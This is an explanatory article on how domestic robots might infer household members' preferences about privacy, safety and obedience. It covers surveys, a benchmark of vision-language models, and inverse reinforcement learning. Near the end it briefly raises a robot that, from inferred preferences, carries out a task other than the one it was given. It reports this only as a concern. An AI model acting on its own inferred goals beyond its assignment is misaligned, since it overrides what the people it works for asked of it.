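# Value alignment for domestic robots: inferring users' preferences about privacy, safety and obedience in the home

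## The home robot and the people whose wishes it must weigh

A domestic robot is a machine that does physical work in a home. A robot vacuum cleaner does one job, but newer general-purpose robots have arms, hands, cameras and microphones, and their makers intend them to carry out almost any chore on spoken instruction. Value alignment for these robots is the problem of getting them to do what people want and may fairly expect, even when people's instructions omit or contradict it. One person usually buys the robot and gives it orders, but other people live with it too, and members of the household often have conflicting wishes about privacy, safety and obedience.

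Urquhart, Reedman-Flint and Leesakul (2019), in *Responsible domestic robotics*, treated the home as a setting with its own demands. They ran a small exploratory survey of people's concerns about privacy, trust and a robot's form, and concluded that responsible home robots need user-centred design. That seems right, but it leaves open who the user is. A family has several users, and some of the people a robot affects never use it.

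### Orders, preferences, norms and interests

In an invented household, a woman with a full-time job owns and pays for a home robot. She bought it mainly because her elderly mother, who lives with her, has become unsteady on her feet. Her teenager lives there too, and she has set the robot to take everyday orders from both her mother and the teenager. A guest is coming to stay for a few days.

On the morning of the guest's arrival, the mother points at a heap of post on the hall table and tells the robot to throw it out. An *order* is an explicit instruction, such as this one. A *preference* is how a person ranks the possible outcomes, whether or not she has said so. The mother wants a clear table before the guest comes. Putting the post in a drawer would suit her as well as throwing it out, and would suit her better once she remembered that the heap contains a letter from her sister. A *norm*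 is a shared expectation about what the robot ought to do. People in this house leave one another's post alone, and half of the heap belongs to the owner, so by that norm the robot should not touch that half. The mother's *interests* are what would in fact be good for her, whether or not she wants it or knows about it. One envelope holds the date of a hospital appointment, and she would be better off if somebody opened it today.

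The robot could throw away the heap, put it in a drawer, leave it where it is or open an envelope, and there is a reason for each. A sensible human helper would not find the choice hard. They would ask, or put the mother's letters in the drawer and mention the one from the hospital. Asking takes little effort when nothing is urgent and the person can answer.

A person's interests call for more caution than the rest, because someone else usually judges what they are. If an owner tells the robot to disregard her mother's wishes for her mother's own good, the owner is making a claim about her mother's interests that may be wrong.

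### Owner, household member, bystander

The *owner* is the person who bought or controls the robot and whose orders it takes by default. A *household member* is anyone who lives in the home, including the mother and the teenager, whether or not they chose the robot or may give it orders. A *bystander*, such as the guest, a visiting carer or a neighbour, is affected by the robot but has no say over it. In a 2026 commentary on the legal site Mondaq, a product-liability lawyer describes guests as people "who never agreed to anything" but enter a home where a robot is watching and listening. The lawyer also lists an owner who gave an ambiguous verbal command among the parties who might be liable for an injury, so authority over the robot may bring responsibility for what it does.

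The person who buys a home robot may not be the person it cares for. Here the manufacturer has a commercial reason to please the owner, who is its customer, but her mother spends the day with the robot and may have had no part in the decision to buy it. Yap (2026), in *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces*, reports experts' concern that lifelike robots could make people, especially children and older people, more vulnerable to privacy risks and emotional attachment. Those two groups roughly correspond to the two members of this household who did not choose the robot.

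Suppose the owner is at work. The mother goes into the bathroom, tells the robot to stay out and closes the door. A few minutes later there is a thud. The robot's cameras show only the door. She may have fallen, or a shampoo bottle may have slipped off the edge of the bath. The robot could wait, knock and call to her, phone the owner, fetch the teenager, open the door or call an ambulance.

She ordered the robot to stay out. Her preference probably depends on what made the noise. If it was the bottle, she wants to be left in peace. If she is lying on the tiles, she may well want help, though perhaps from her daughter rather than a machine with cameras. The norm about closed bathroom doors is strong, yet most people would also expect anyone who heard a fall to do something. If she has broken a hip, it is in her interest to get help soon. But with the guest in the corridor, opening the door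 would expose her to the guest as well as the robot. This is a *value conflict*, a situation in which every available action serves one value or person at the expense of another. Knocking will often resolve it, but if she doesn't answer, the robot faces the same choice with less time.

### How an order becomes a movement

Current home robots typically use one model to interpret the situation and a set of learned controllers to move the body. The first is usually a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text as input and can choose the robot's next action.

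*Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian company Figure, describes a three-layer control system for the Figure 03 humanoid. The top layer takes in the scene and spoken words and produces goals such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", but does not plan footsteps. The middle layer combines each goal with camera images, touch and posture data to compute a target position for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced while it walks, reaches and carries. Figure trained the bottom layer in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company's 2025 system, described in *Helix*, had only the upper two layers and controlled only the upper body.

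NEO, the home robot of the American company 1X, works similarly. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes Redwood, the model that learns and performs chores, as a vision-language model. A separate large language model handles conversation. In January 2026, 1X presented another model for unfamiliar tasks. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech trade article from SMARTmania, this model first generates a short video of how the task should look and then converts the video into movements. Five seconds of movement take twelve seconds of computing. This delay matters little when the robot is ironing a shirt, but it matters more when somebody has fallen.

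General-purpose models can do some of this without special training for robots. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's latest large language model, can learn to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

The controllers for balance and fingers execute any goal they receive equally well, whether it is good or bad. Whether the robot opens the bathroom door depends on the layer that interprets scenes and words, or on a person who has taken over from that layer.

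### When a person takes over from a distance

1X offers human help with its NEO robot through a feature called Expert Mode. NEO works autonomously by default, but the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert" for a chore it has not learned. According to SMARTmania, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States. At the agreed time the owner gives the expert access by voice or on a phone, and light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while the expert is connected. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height, and steers the robot through the chore. The robot also learns from the session and should then need less help with similar work. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets the owner mark rooms that the robot may not enter, but letting a stranger see the home raises privacy problems that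 blurring does not remove.

This arrangement could leave the mother without help after a fall in the bathroom, which its designers may not have considered. The expert comes by appointment, so no expert will be watching when she falls unless a session is running. The robot may not enter a forbidden room for any purpose. SMARTmania points out that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. Unless 1X has built in an exception for emergencies, the robot will also stay in the corridor after the mother falls. The owner sets this boundary, although her mother is the one at risk.

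The daughter, as owner, can also steer NEO herself from anywhere in the world, using the mobile app and a headset. If she has not barred the robot from the bathroom, she could step out of a meeting and steer it in. She would then be overruling her mother through the robot, which would have no decision to make.

### What has reached homes by late 2026

Companies announce orders more readily than deliveries, and the difference is large.

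*1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced the start of sales on 28 October 2025. NEO was priced at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to subscribe, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026 and other markets from 2027. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025), published in Fortune, reported the same price and added that the robot "still needs help". On 30 April 2026, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at its factory in Hayward, California. The company said it had sold out its first-year capacity of more than 10,000 robots in five days and planned the first customer shipments for 2026. Those sales were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit, as SMARTmania notes, and robots from the first weeks of production went first to 1X's own staff. In October 2026, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes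 robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described customer deliveries as a company plan. There appears to be no public count of NEOs delivered to paying households, so the 10,000 figure measures only interest.

1X promises early buyers "basic autonomy". Its launch statement says NEO will be able to open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night from the first day, and SMARTmania reports that 1X has blocked NEO from cooking at first. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that a human operator performed every task when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, half a year before the factory opened. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first. The lawyer writing on Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at 60–70% without giving a source, and the figure does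 not appear on 1X's product page or in its launch statement.

Figure has better test results but no product on sale. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* calls the company's latest system, Helix 2.5, a research milestone rather than a consumer robot. In results published on 17 September 2026, Figure's robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes from which the company had collected no training data. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, for instance by putting every one of about 15 toys into a basket. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, as the Kommersant columnist Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A comparison model without Figure's pretraining on video of human activity succeeded in about 9% (Леви gives 8.3%). These are the company's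 own figures and have not been peer reviewed, and the robots had trained for the same three tasks elsewhere. A robot that leaves almost half its jobs unfinished is not reliable enough for housework, though the result is impressive for a machine that had never seen the rooms. The Mondaq commentary also states, again without a source, that Figure 03 has been in homes for early testing since late 2025.

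Orders overstate how close other makers are to putting robots in homes. The Chinese company UBTECH took 13,361 orders for the U1, a humanoid companion for older and single people, but Geekweek Interia's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie* reports that it will probably deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 in 2026. The first recipients are businesses, which use the robots to receive visitors and attract customers. Tesla plans to ship its Optimus to commercial customers in 2027, according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. Inc. Russia cites an International Federation of Robotics estimate that buyers worldwide took about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025 across all uses, many of them for training data.

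The evidence therefore does not yet support the Mondaq lawyer's claim that many of these machines are "consumer products being used in homes today", though it may soon. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, and The Economist expects early robots to do mainly low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home.

### Why finishing the task does not settle what to do

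The Economist observes that making a robot that can do a task once is much easier than making one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. Even if engineers closed this gap and raised Figure's 56% to 100%, the score would measure only whether the toys ended up in the basket. It would not reflect whether the teenager had laid them out on the floor on purpose, or whether the mother was asleep on the sofa and wanted nobody in the room.

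Figure also reports that Helix 02 can pick a single pill out of a medicine organiser and push exactly 5 ml from a syringe. Suppose the mother refuses her evening tablet, but the owner has ordered the robot to see that she takes it. The robot can fetch the tablet or put it back in the box equally well, and a dexterity test can't establish which it should do.

In the bathroom, the task itself is in dispute. A robot told to stay out succeeds by standing in the corridor even while the mother lies on the floor, and one told to make sure she is safe succeeds by opening the door even if she has only dropped a bottle. Either robot would pass a test of task completion. More skill does not help with the choice between these tasks, and in one respect it creates the choice, because a robot that cannot work a door handle does not have to decide whether to open the door. 1X says NEO can open doors on its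 first day.

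## What people and current models choose when household norms conflict

In *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) surveyed several hundred adults in the United States and China about 15 household situations in which a robot had to put one norm ahead of another, such as whether to open a bathroom door in an emergency. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave thousands of household scenes to ten vision-language models and sorted the models' choices by the same ten norms as the survey. The two studies come close to showing whether the models choose what people want, but each has weaknesses, and neither put the same questions to both people and models.

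### Ten norms, mostly from the owner's side

Li and colleagues drew their norms from earlier research on attitudes to home robots and from work on ethics, and they do not claim the list is complete. The survey describes each norm as something the robot could do.

| Norm | Meaning | An option that stands for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Protect people from danger | Enter the bathroom at once in an emergency |
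| Consideration | Consider people's feelings | Tell only the owner about a guest's allergy |
| Privacy | Protect people's privacy | Knock before entering the bathroom |
| Security | Keep sensitive information secure | Ask the owner how to pay for groceries |
| Efficiency | Finish the task efficiently | Find the payment method in past purchases |
| Compliance | Obey social rules | Keep quiet about the allergy, out of table manners |
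| Command | Follow the owner's orders | Give evidence about an accident only if the owner says so |
| Accommodation | Adapt to what people do | Step aside for someone on the wrong side of a hallway |
| Honesty | Tell the truth | Always give evidence about the accident |
| Loyalty | Maximise the owner's interest | Give evidence only if it favours the owner |

The list includes norms that require the robot to obey and be loyal to its owner, but none that require it to obey or be loyal to household members who do not own it.

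Each participant read all 15 illustrated scenarios and rated each scenario's two or three options separately from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of every option or of none. The researchers varied the details at random. The allergy scenario, for example, had eight versions, depending on whether the owner or the robot was serving the dish, whether the guests were friends or family, and whether the allergy was slight or severe. The researchers compared the ratings of people who had read different versions to see how much each detail mattered. Participants were recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and its Chinese counterpart, Wjx, and earned a dollar for about 15 minutes' work. After discarding incomplete and careless answers, Li and colleagues had 301 American and 435 Chinese participants.

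Their paper covers six of the 15 scenarios. For five of these it gives average ratings by country:

| Situation | Option | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency in the bathroom | Enter at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock before entering | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Guest's food allergy | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Ordering groceries | Ask the owner for missing details | 5.97 | 5.35 |
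| | Look them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |
| Judging someone's outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Meeting a person in a hallway | Keep to the right, as the rule says | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Step aside to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 |

### The bathroom and the allergy

In the bathroom scenario, a pipe bursts or a fire breaks out while "you" are inside. Americans preferred the robot to come straight in, by about one point, while Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock. People agreed more with direct entry when the emergency was a fire, although Li and colleagues report only a significance test for this difference, without separate averages for fire and burst pipe. The type of emergency accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings of direct entry and nationality for about 4%, so the emergency seems to have mattered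 more. People within each country also disagreed considerably. American ratings of direct entry had a standard deviation of 1.86 on a seven-point scale, so a sizeable minority probably did not want the robot to enter without knocking. A robot would therefore need information about the preferences of the particular person inside, which a national average can't provide.

These answers do not quite fit the case of the mother who has told the robot to stay out. The participants knew there was a fire or a flood, while the robot in the corridor has only heard a thud. They also imagined themselves as both the owner and the person inside, so nobody said whether a robot should enter without knocking when the person inside is not the owner. A robot that knocks first still enters, perhaps a few seconds later, so the participants who preferred knocking may have accepted little extra danger for the sake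 of privacy.

In the allergy scenario, the robot overhears a dinner conversation and works out that a guest may be allergic to an ingredient. People in both countries most wanted it to discreetly tell only the owner. Chinese participants preferred silence to interrupting the conversation, whereas Americans rejected silence almost unanimously. This gap of two and a half points is the largest in the results.

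Li and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects different attitudes to allergy, which is less common in Asian countries and taken less seriously there. If they are right, much of the gap is a disagreement about facts rather than values, since two people can care equally about a guest's safety and still disagree about how dangerous a peanut is. A robot that treated the Chinese ratings as ranking manners above safety would be copying an estimate of risk that could be badly wrong for a severe allergy. The researchers varied the severity of the allergy but do not report separate ratings for slight and severe cases, which would have helped show whether the gap comes from beliefs about risk or from values.

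The favourite option also depends on the owner passing the warning on, which may work well at most dinners. But every participant imagined being the host, and the guest, a bystander, has the most to lose. Guests might well give a higher rating to hearing about the allergy directly.

### Groceries, evidence and the owner's control

When the robot lacked a detail, such as the payment method for an online grocery order, both groups preferred it to ask, though Chinese participants were more willing to let it look up the answer. The preference for asking is unsurprising, since a question takes the owner a few seconds to answer, but it might weaken if the robot asked often.

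In the accident scenario, where the owner's interests may conflict with a third party's, the robot has witnessed an accident for which the owner may be responsible, and somebody is investigating. Across both countries, "only if instructed by you" averaged 5.40, "always tell the truth" 4.71 and "only if the evidence is in your favour" 3.95. People thus disliked a robot that shields its owner on its own initiative, but they wanted to decide whether it speaks. That control can also shield the owner, since an owner who is at fault can choose never to give the order.

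The American answers suggest some self-interest. Americans rated "always tell the truth" at 4.70 when the owner was not responsible and 3.99 when the owner was. The injured person and the investigator would presumably rate the options differently, but the survey could not include them.

Li and colleagues conclude that Americans tend to treat a robot as a machine that should follow fixed rules and its owner's orders, while Chinese participants allow it more discretion. They mention higher American ratings for "always tell the truth" as one sign of this. Americans did rate truth-telling higher in the outfit scenario, but not in the accident scenario. Both American averages for the accident are at or below the combined average of 4.71, so the Chinese average must have been higher.

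### How much of the difference is culture

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with two ideas from cross-cultural psychology. The first is that "tight" cultures have strong social norms and punish people who break them, while "loose" cultures tolerate more deviation. This fits the greater Chinese support for knocking and for keeping to the right in a hallway. The second is that a person's worth depends on recognition by others in "face" cultures but not in "dignity" cultures. This could explain why Chinese participants wanted the robot to be tactful about an outfit. They wanted tact more for the owner (5.40) and the owner's friends (5.63) than for strangers (4.47), with whom they preferred the robot to be honest. Americans' preferences did not differ significantly by relationship.

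These explanations are plausible, but the two samples also differed in age and sex, which may account for some of the gap. The Americans were on average 41 years old and the Chinese 31, and women made up 51% of the American sample and 64% of the Chinese one. Li and colleagues also chose the six scenarios as their most informative findings. If the other nine showed smaller differences, the published results overstate the gap between the two countries.

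Stated ratings also differ from how people react once a robot has acted, and almost none of the participants can have lived with a robot that could open a door. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) told people in Japan and the United States about a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine who could divert a runaway train, saving four miners but killing one. Participants said whether diverting it was permissible, then learned what the repairman or robot had decided and said how much blame it deserved. The norms people applied to robots differed somewhat between the two countries, but people in both blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene.

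Komatsu and colleagues' result concerns a mine disaster rather than a household, but it suggests that answers given in advance may be a poor guide to how people assign blame afterward. A daughter might say in a survey that the robot should respect a closed bathroom door, yet still blame it for standing in the corridor after her mother broke a hip inside.

### People who would not own the robot

Smaller studies give a partial view of what people want when more than one person gives a robot orders. For *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) ran focus groups with 17 volunteers aged 15 to 29 from northern Italy. Working alone or in small groups, the volunteers designed 12 home robots on paper. When asked whom the robot should obey if orders conflicted, the designers of nine robots wanted an owner or administrator in charge. Four designs gave other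 users permission for particular actions. Two had the robot work out the family hierarchy itself, and two others had it freeze rather than choose.

If one person orders the robot to clear the table and another tells it not to, one participant suggested that it should ask why, which is better than freezing. In the example, the second person wants another glass of water, and knowing this almost resolves the conflict. Participants worried most that a robot would hurt someone, and then about privacy. Abbo and Belpaeme found them largely unconcerned that a robot's behaviour might not match their own values. All the participants were under 30, so their answers are little guide to how an unsteady woman in her seventies would respond.

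*Understanding Social Appropriateness Perceptions in Secondary Users of Domestic Robots* (2026) studies household members who would use a robot every day without owning it. In a design workshop, 90 students from Mexico discussed what a robot may appropriately do at home. Their judgments depended on context, roles, relationships and individual boundaries. The researchers argue that owners and other users can judge the same behaviour differently, and they advise designers to treat appropriateness as a matter of degree. This suggests that a survey asking people to imagine owning a robot misses some of what other users think, although a workshop with 90 students can't show how much.

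Other researchers have looked for values in the academic literature instead of asking the public. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, screened 734 records on social robots in health care, education and private homes and kept 43 papers. They extracted 235 relevant passages, grouped them into themes and had six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology revise the result. This produced the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass, an online tool for robot designers that arranges 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Agency here means the physical freedom to act, and autonomy means the freedom to think and decide without hidden influence.

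The compass fills gaps in the list of ten norms. A robot that washes the mother when she would rather have her daughter do it may be safe, efficient and obedient and still humiliate her. The compass covers that under dignity, and its entry on privacy explicitly includes bystanders. Because it does not rank the values, a designer can use it to identify what is at stake behind the bathroom door, but not to decide what the robot should do. It also draws on little research about homes. Of the 43 papers reviewed, 24 were about health care and only one had the home as its main subject. That one, a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, is apparently the survey above. The reviewers classified it under moral dilemmas and did not use it as a source of values. Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that all the papers were written by researchers working in North America or Western Europe.

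### How language models wrote 8,707 household scenes

Han and colleagues combined the ten norms with the eight compass values to test models that might plan a robot's actions. In one scene, a woman crouches against the wall of a hallway, crying, and someone has spilled water on the floor. The robot could mop the slippery floor or ask her whether she would like it to sit with her, and neither choice is simply correct.

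The researchers generated thousands of such moments, because photographing them in real homes would have been slow and intrusive. For each one, they started with a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. One respondent was a 53-year-old professional woman who lives with her parents-in-law in a Libyan city. They then added one of ten rooms and one of five times of day. From these details, a language model wrote a scene in which a household robot has to make a decision, and listed the people affected.

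Next, a language model wrote 17 possible actions for the scene, each starting from a different norm or compass value (privacy is in both lists, so it counts once). It also wrote each affected person's first-person reaction to every action. A model then extracted from these reactions the value that the action served, often in specific words such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned each of these values to one of the ten norms. An image generator drew the scene as the robot's camera would see it, with no part of the robot visible, so that the test would suit any robot.

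Five language models from three families did the writing, so that no single model's style would dominate. GPT-5.4-mini rejected implausible or incoherent scenes, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours removing images with faults such as malformed hands. Of 16,000 planned scenes, 8,707 remained, with 59,612 actions in total, or about seven per scene. A version of *RobotValues* listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, had only two actions per image. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because a random guess would be right half the time with two options and far less often with seven.

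### What the ten models chose by default

The researchers first asked each model to pick the most appropriate action, five times per scene with the options in a different order. They summarised the picks with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It gives each norm *i* a positive weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability that an action serving norm *i* beats one serving norm *j* is

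P(*i* beats *j*) = *w<sub>i</sub>* / (*w<sub>i</sub>* + *w<sub>j</sub>*).

Each pick counts as a win over every rejected action that serves a different norm. For example, if safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1 (invented numbers), the safety action would win three out of four contests against the privacy action.

Safety and accommodation had consistently high scores, and privacy and security had low scores across several models. Of all actions, 27% serve safety and only 8% serve privacy, but this difference does not explain the scores. Suppose a scene has three safety actions and one privacy action, and a model picks at random. It will pick safety three times as often, but each safety pick counts as one win over privacy, while each privacy pick counts as three wins over safety, so both get the same number of wins on average. The score for security is less certain because only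 828 of the 59,612 actions serve it.

The quality filter could have affected the scores in another way. GPT-5.4-mini rejected any action that ignored a major safety issue, which might include "respect the closed door and wait" after a thud in the bathroom. If so, the scenes contain few of the hardest conflicts between safety and privacy, and the scores mainly reflect milder ones.

### What happened when the models had other instructions

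An owner might want a robot to put privacy first even if its model tends not to. Han and colleagues tested whether models would follow such a preference by telling them to prioritize one of the ten norms. They counted an answer as correct if the chosen action served that norm.

The ten models were right 65% to 80% of the time when the named norm matched the model's default choice, but only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time when it conflicted with that default. Han and colleagues stress that the models chose wrongly in about 80% of the conflicting cases, which is about the error rate of picking at random. Six of the ten models did worse than random, and the best, InternVL3-8B, did only slightly better.

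A model that ignored the instruction and always repeated its default choice would score 0% in the conflicting cases and 100% in the matching ones. The ten models scored well above 0% in the conflicting cases and well below 100% in the matching ones. Their matching scores were still roughly twice the 35% expected from random picks, so the results don't show that the models were guessing. The instruction seems to have changed some choices, though part of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, the result is poor for owners, because an instruction about values is most useful when the robot would otherwise do something else.

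Some of the errors came from not recognising which norm an action served. Even when models identified the norm correctly, their accuracy in conflicting cases was only 15.9% to 29.3%. Every model improved slightly when the researchers replaced the broad norm with the specific value from the scene, and the best reached 31.2%. Fewer actions match a specific value, so random picks would probably score below 20% here, and the real gain may be larger than it looks. An owner would do better to say "let my mother manage by herself if she can" than "put accommodation first".

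Training helped far more. Han and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model in their test, with two billion parameters, on 70% of the scenes. Its accuracy on conflicting cases in unseen scenes rose from 18% to 78%, so the failure is not a fixed limit of small models. But the same generators produced the training and test scenes, and GPT-5.4-mini labelled both, so the model may partly have learned how GPT-5.4-mini assigns labels. On a separate test, in which models choose written replies that reflect a given value, the same training raised accuracy only from 48% to 53.5%.

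### How far to trust the scenes and labels

The labels matter because they define a correct answer. Two authors checked about 100 samples for each of the four automatic filters and measured agreement with the F1 score, which counts both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected samples and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Averaged over individual criteria, the filters scored between 0.88 and 0.98. The combined decision to accept or reject a scenario scored only 0.68, so a fair number of doubtful scenarios probably remain. These checks did not cover the step in which GPT-5.4-mini assigned values to the ten norms, on which all the main results depend. That step also loses information because the ten norms have no category for dignity or connectedness, so an action that protects the mother's dignity has to count as consideration, accommodation or something else.

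The people in the scenes are also artificial. The survey respondents came from 64 countries, but language models generated their reactions and those of their families. Abbo and Belpaeme point out in *Values in Social Robots* that such models reflect the values of a particular part of the population, and their own tests found that models vary in how closely they match Western values. The reactions generated for a Libyan family, for example, may therefore reflect rather Western views about a closed door.

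All ten models in the test were small open models that robotics researchers use, most with two to eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose closed models such as ChatGPT, and they dropped Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because of its cost and limits on its use. A larger model might follow instructions about values much better, but these results can't show whether it would.

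### Why the survey is no yardstick for the models

The two studies do not show that models give privacy less weight than people do, because they measured preferences differently. Survey participants rated each option on its own and could give both knocking and entering a 6. The models had to pick one action and reject about six others. The rating of 4.32 for knocking measures approval, while a Bradley–Terry score measures how often one kind of action beats the rest, averaged over thousands of scenes.

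The two studies also sometimes use the same name for different behaviour. In the survey, accommodation meant stepping aside in a hallway, while in RobotValues it includes fitting in with people's routines and covers 22% of all actions. The survey's privacy option was knocking on a door during an emergency, whereas a privacy action in one of RobotValues' generated scenes might be turning a camera away from a letter. A low score for one of these actions would not contradict a high rating for the other.

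Above all, RobotValues did not ask people which action they would want, though it did check whether its scenes were realistic and its labels sensible. It calls the low privacy scores concerning because other studies have found that privacy worries make people less willing to use home robots. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the models chose wrongly in these scenes. The Americans in the survey also put safety ahead of knocking when a fire broke out.

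A direct comparison of people and models would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the survey's scenarios to the models and a sample of the generated scenes to people, with the same options and the same request to pick one. Some participants would have to answer as the guest at dinner or the mother in the bathroom, because nearly all the human answers so far come from people imagining themselves as the robot's owner.

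## How a robot can infer preferences from behaviour, words and the state of the home

To learn what a particular woman wants when she closes the bathroom door, a robot has to rely on what she does, what she says and how she keeps her home. Most formal work on this problem starts from *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a *reward function*, which gives outcomes a numerical score, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates a reward function that represents a person's preferences, using their actions or the orders they give.

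### From an order to an estimate

The calculation begins with *features*, the aspects of an outcome that might matter to the person. Two will do for the bathroom: whether the mother keeps her privacy, and whether somebody checks that she is safe. Each feature has a weight, and the value of an outcome is a weighted sum:

value = (weight on privacy × privacy kept) + (weight on safety × safety checked)

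If the robot stays out, "privacy kept" is 1 and "safety checked" is 0. If it comes in, the two numbers swap.

The robot does not know the weights. Suppose it considers only two possibilities (the numbers are invented). A "privacy first" person puts a weight of 2 on privacy and 0 on safety, so she values "stay out" at 2 and "come in" at 0. A "safety first" person puts 0 on privacy and 1 on safety, so she values "stay out" at 0 and "come in" at 1.

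The robot also needs a link between values and orders. People do not always ask for what suits them best, because they may be tired or thinking about something else. The usual assumption is that they are *noisily rational*, choosing better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the standard version, the probability of an order is proportional to exp(value/β):

P(order) = exp(value of that order / β) ÷ the sum of exp(value / β) over all possible orders

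The number β measures the noise in the person's orders. When it is close to zero, she almost always gives the order she values most, and when it is very large, her orders are nearly random. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) notes that the formula is a special case of a choice rule that R. D. Luce published in 1959.

| Type of person | Value of "stay out" | Value of "come in" | Chance of ordering "stay out" (β = 1) | Chance of ordering "stay out" (β = 4) |
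|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy first | 2 | 0 | 88% | 62% |
| Safety first | 0 | 1 | 27% | 44% |

Finally, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each type by the chance that such a person would give the order it heard, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the two types are equally likely at the start and β is 1, one order to stay out gives

P(privacy first) = (0.5 × 0.88) ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

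A second order to stay out raises this to about 91%. If β is 4, the first order raises it only to about 59%, because erratic orders are weaker evidence.

The result depends on several assumptions that the robot did not learn from the mother. A robot that assumes too low a β will become certain too quickly. If the robot had started out 90% sure that she was "safety first", one order would raise the probability of "privacy first" only to 27%. The formula also treats the second order as new evidence, so 91% is too high if she repeated herself only because the robot was still standing there. She may also be neither type; she may object to the cameras but be happy to let her daughter in. If the robot's list doesn't include that type, the robot can't infer it, however many orders it hears.

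### What ordinary days leave open

Suppose the robot is trying to infer whether a user wants "privacy always" or "privacy except in an emergency". On an ordinary morning, both types of user value "stay out" at 2 and "come in" at 0, so both tell the robot to stay out with a probability of 88%. Because these probabilities are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule. If the robot began at even odds, it will still be at even odds after a thousand ordinary mornings, although by then it may predict her orders very well. The two types want different things only after a thud, which is when the robot needs to distinguish them.

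Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work showing that this kind of ambiguity disappears if one can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different situations. In a home, those situations would include emergencies such as falls, which nobody should stage to collect data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that ambiguity will never realistically go away completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains, and a home is not a narrow domain.

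The robot can do better by asking her, when nothing is wrong, whether it may come in if it hears her fall. Without her answer, it could take its prior from a survey such as Li and colleagues', in which Americans' answers give some reason to lean towards "except in an emergency".

### What the arrangement of a home gives away

The state of a home is evidence of what its occupants want, even before the robot has watched anyone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking round it. This evidence is useful because few owners would think to mention the vase when they send the robot across the room.

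Their algorithm applies inverse reinforcement learning to a single snapshot. For each candidate set of reward weights, it considers the ways a noisily rational person might have acted before the robot arrived, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in the scene the robot now sees. It then searches for the weights that make this scene most likely. Someone who did not mind breaking vases would often have left a broken one, so an intact vase is evidence that the person in this home did mind. The robot combines this inferred reward with the reward for its assigned task.

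Shah and colleagues tested the method in simple simulated grids. A robot that pursued only its stated task walked over the vase. The researchers penalised two other robots for changing things, which kept them from doing this but also deterred useful changes. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running, and nobody had told the robots to supply one. The penalised robots let the train stop. The robot using the method observed that one battery was missing and the train was running, inferred that the person wanted it to run, and delivered the other battery.

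In another test, the robot was given no task. It saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and harvested more. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given. A half-cleared hall table could mean that somebody wants it cleared or is still reading the post.

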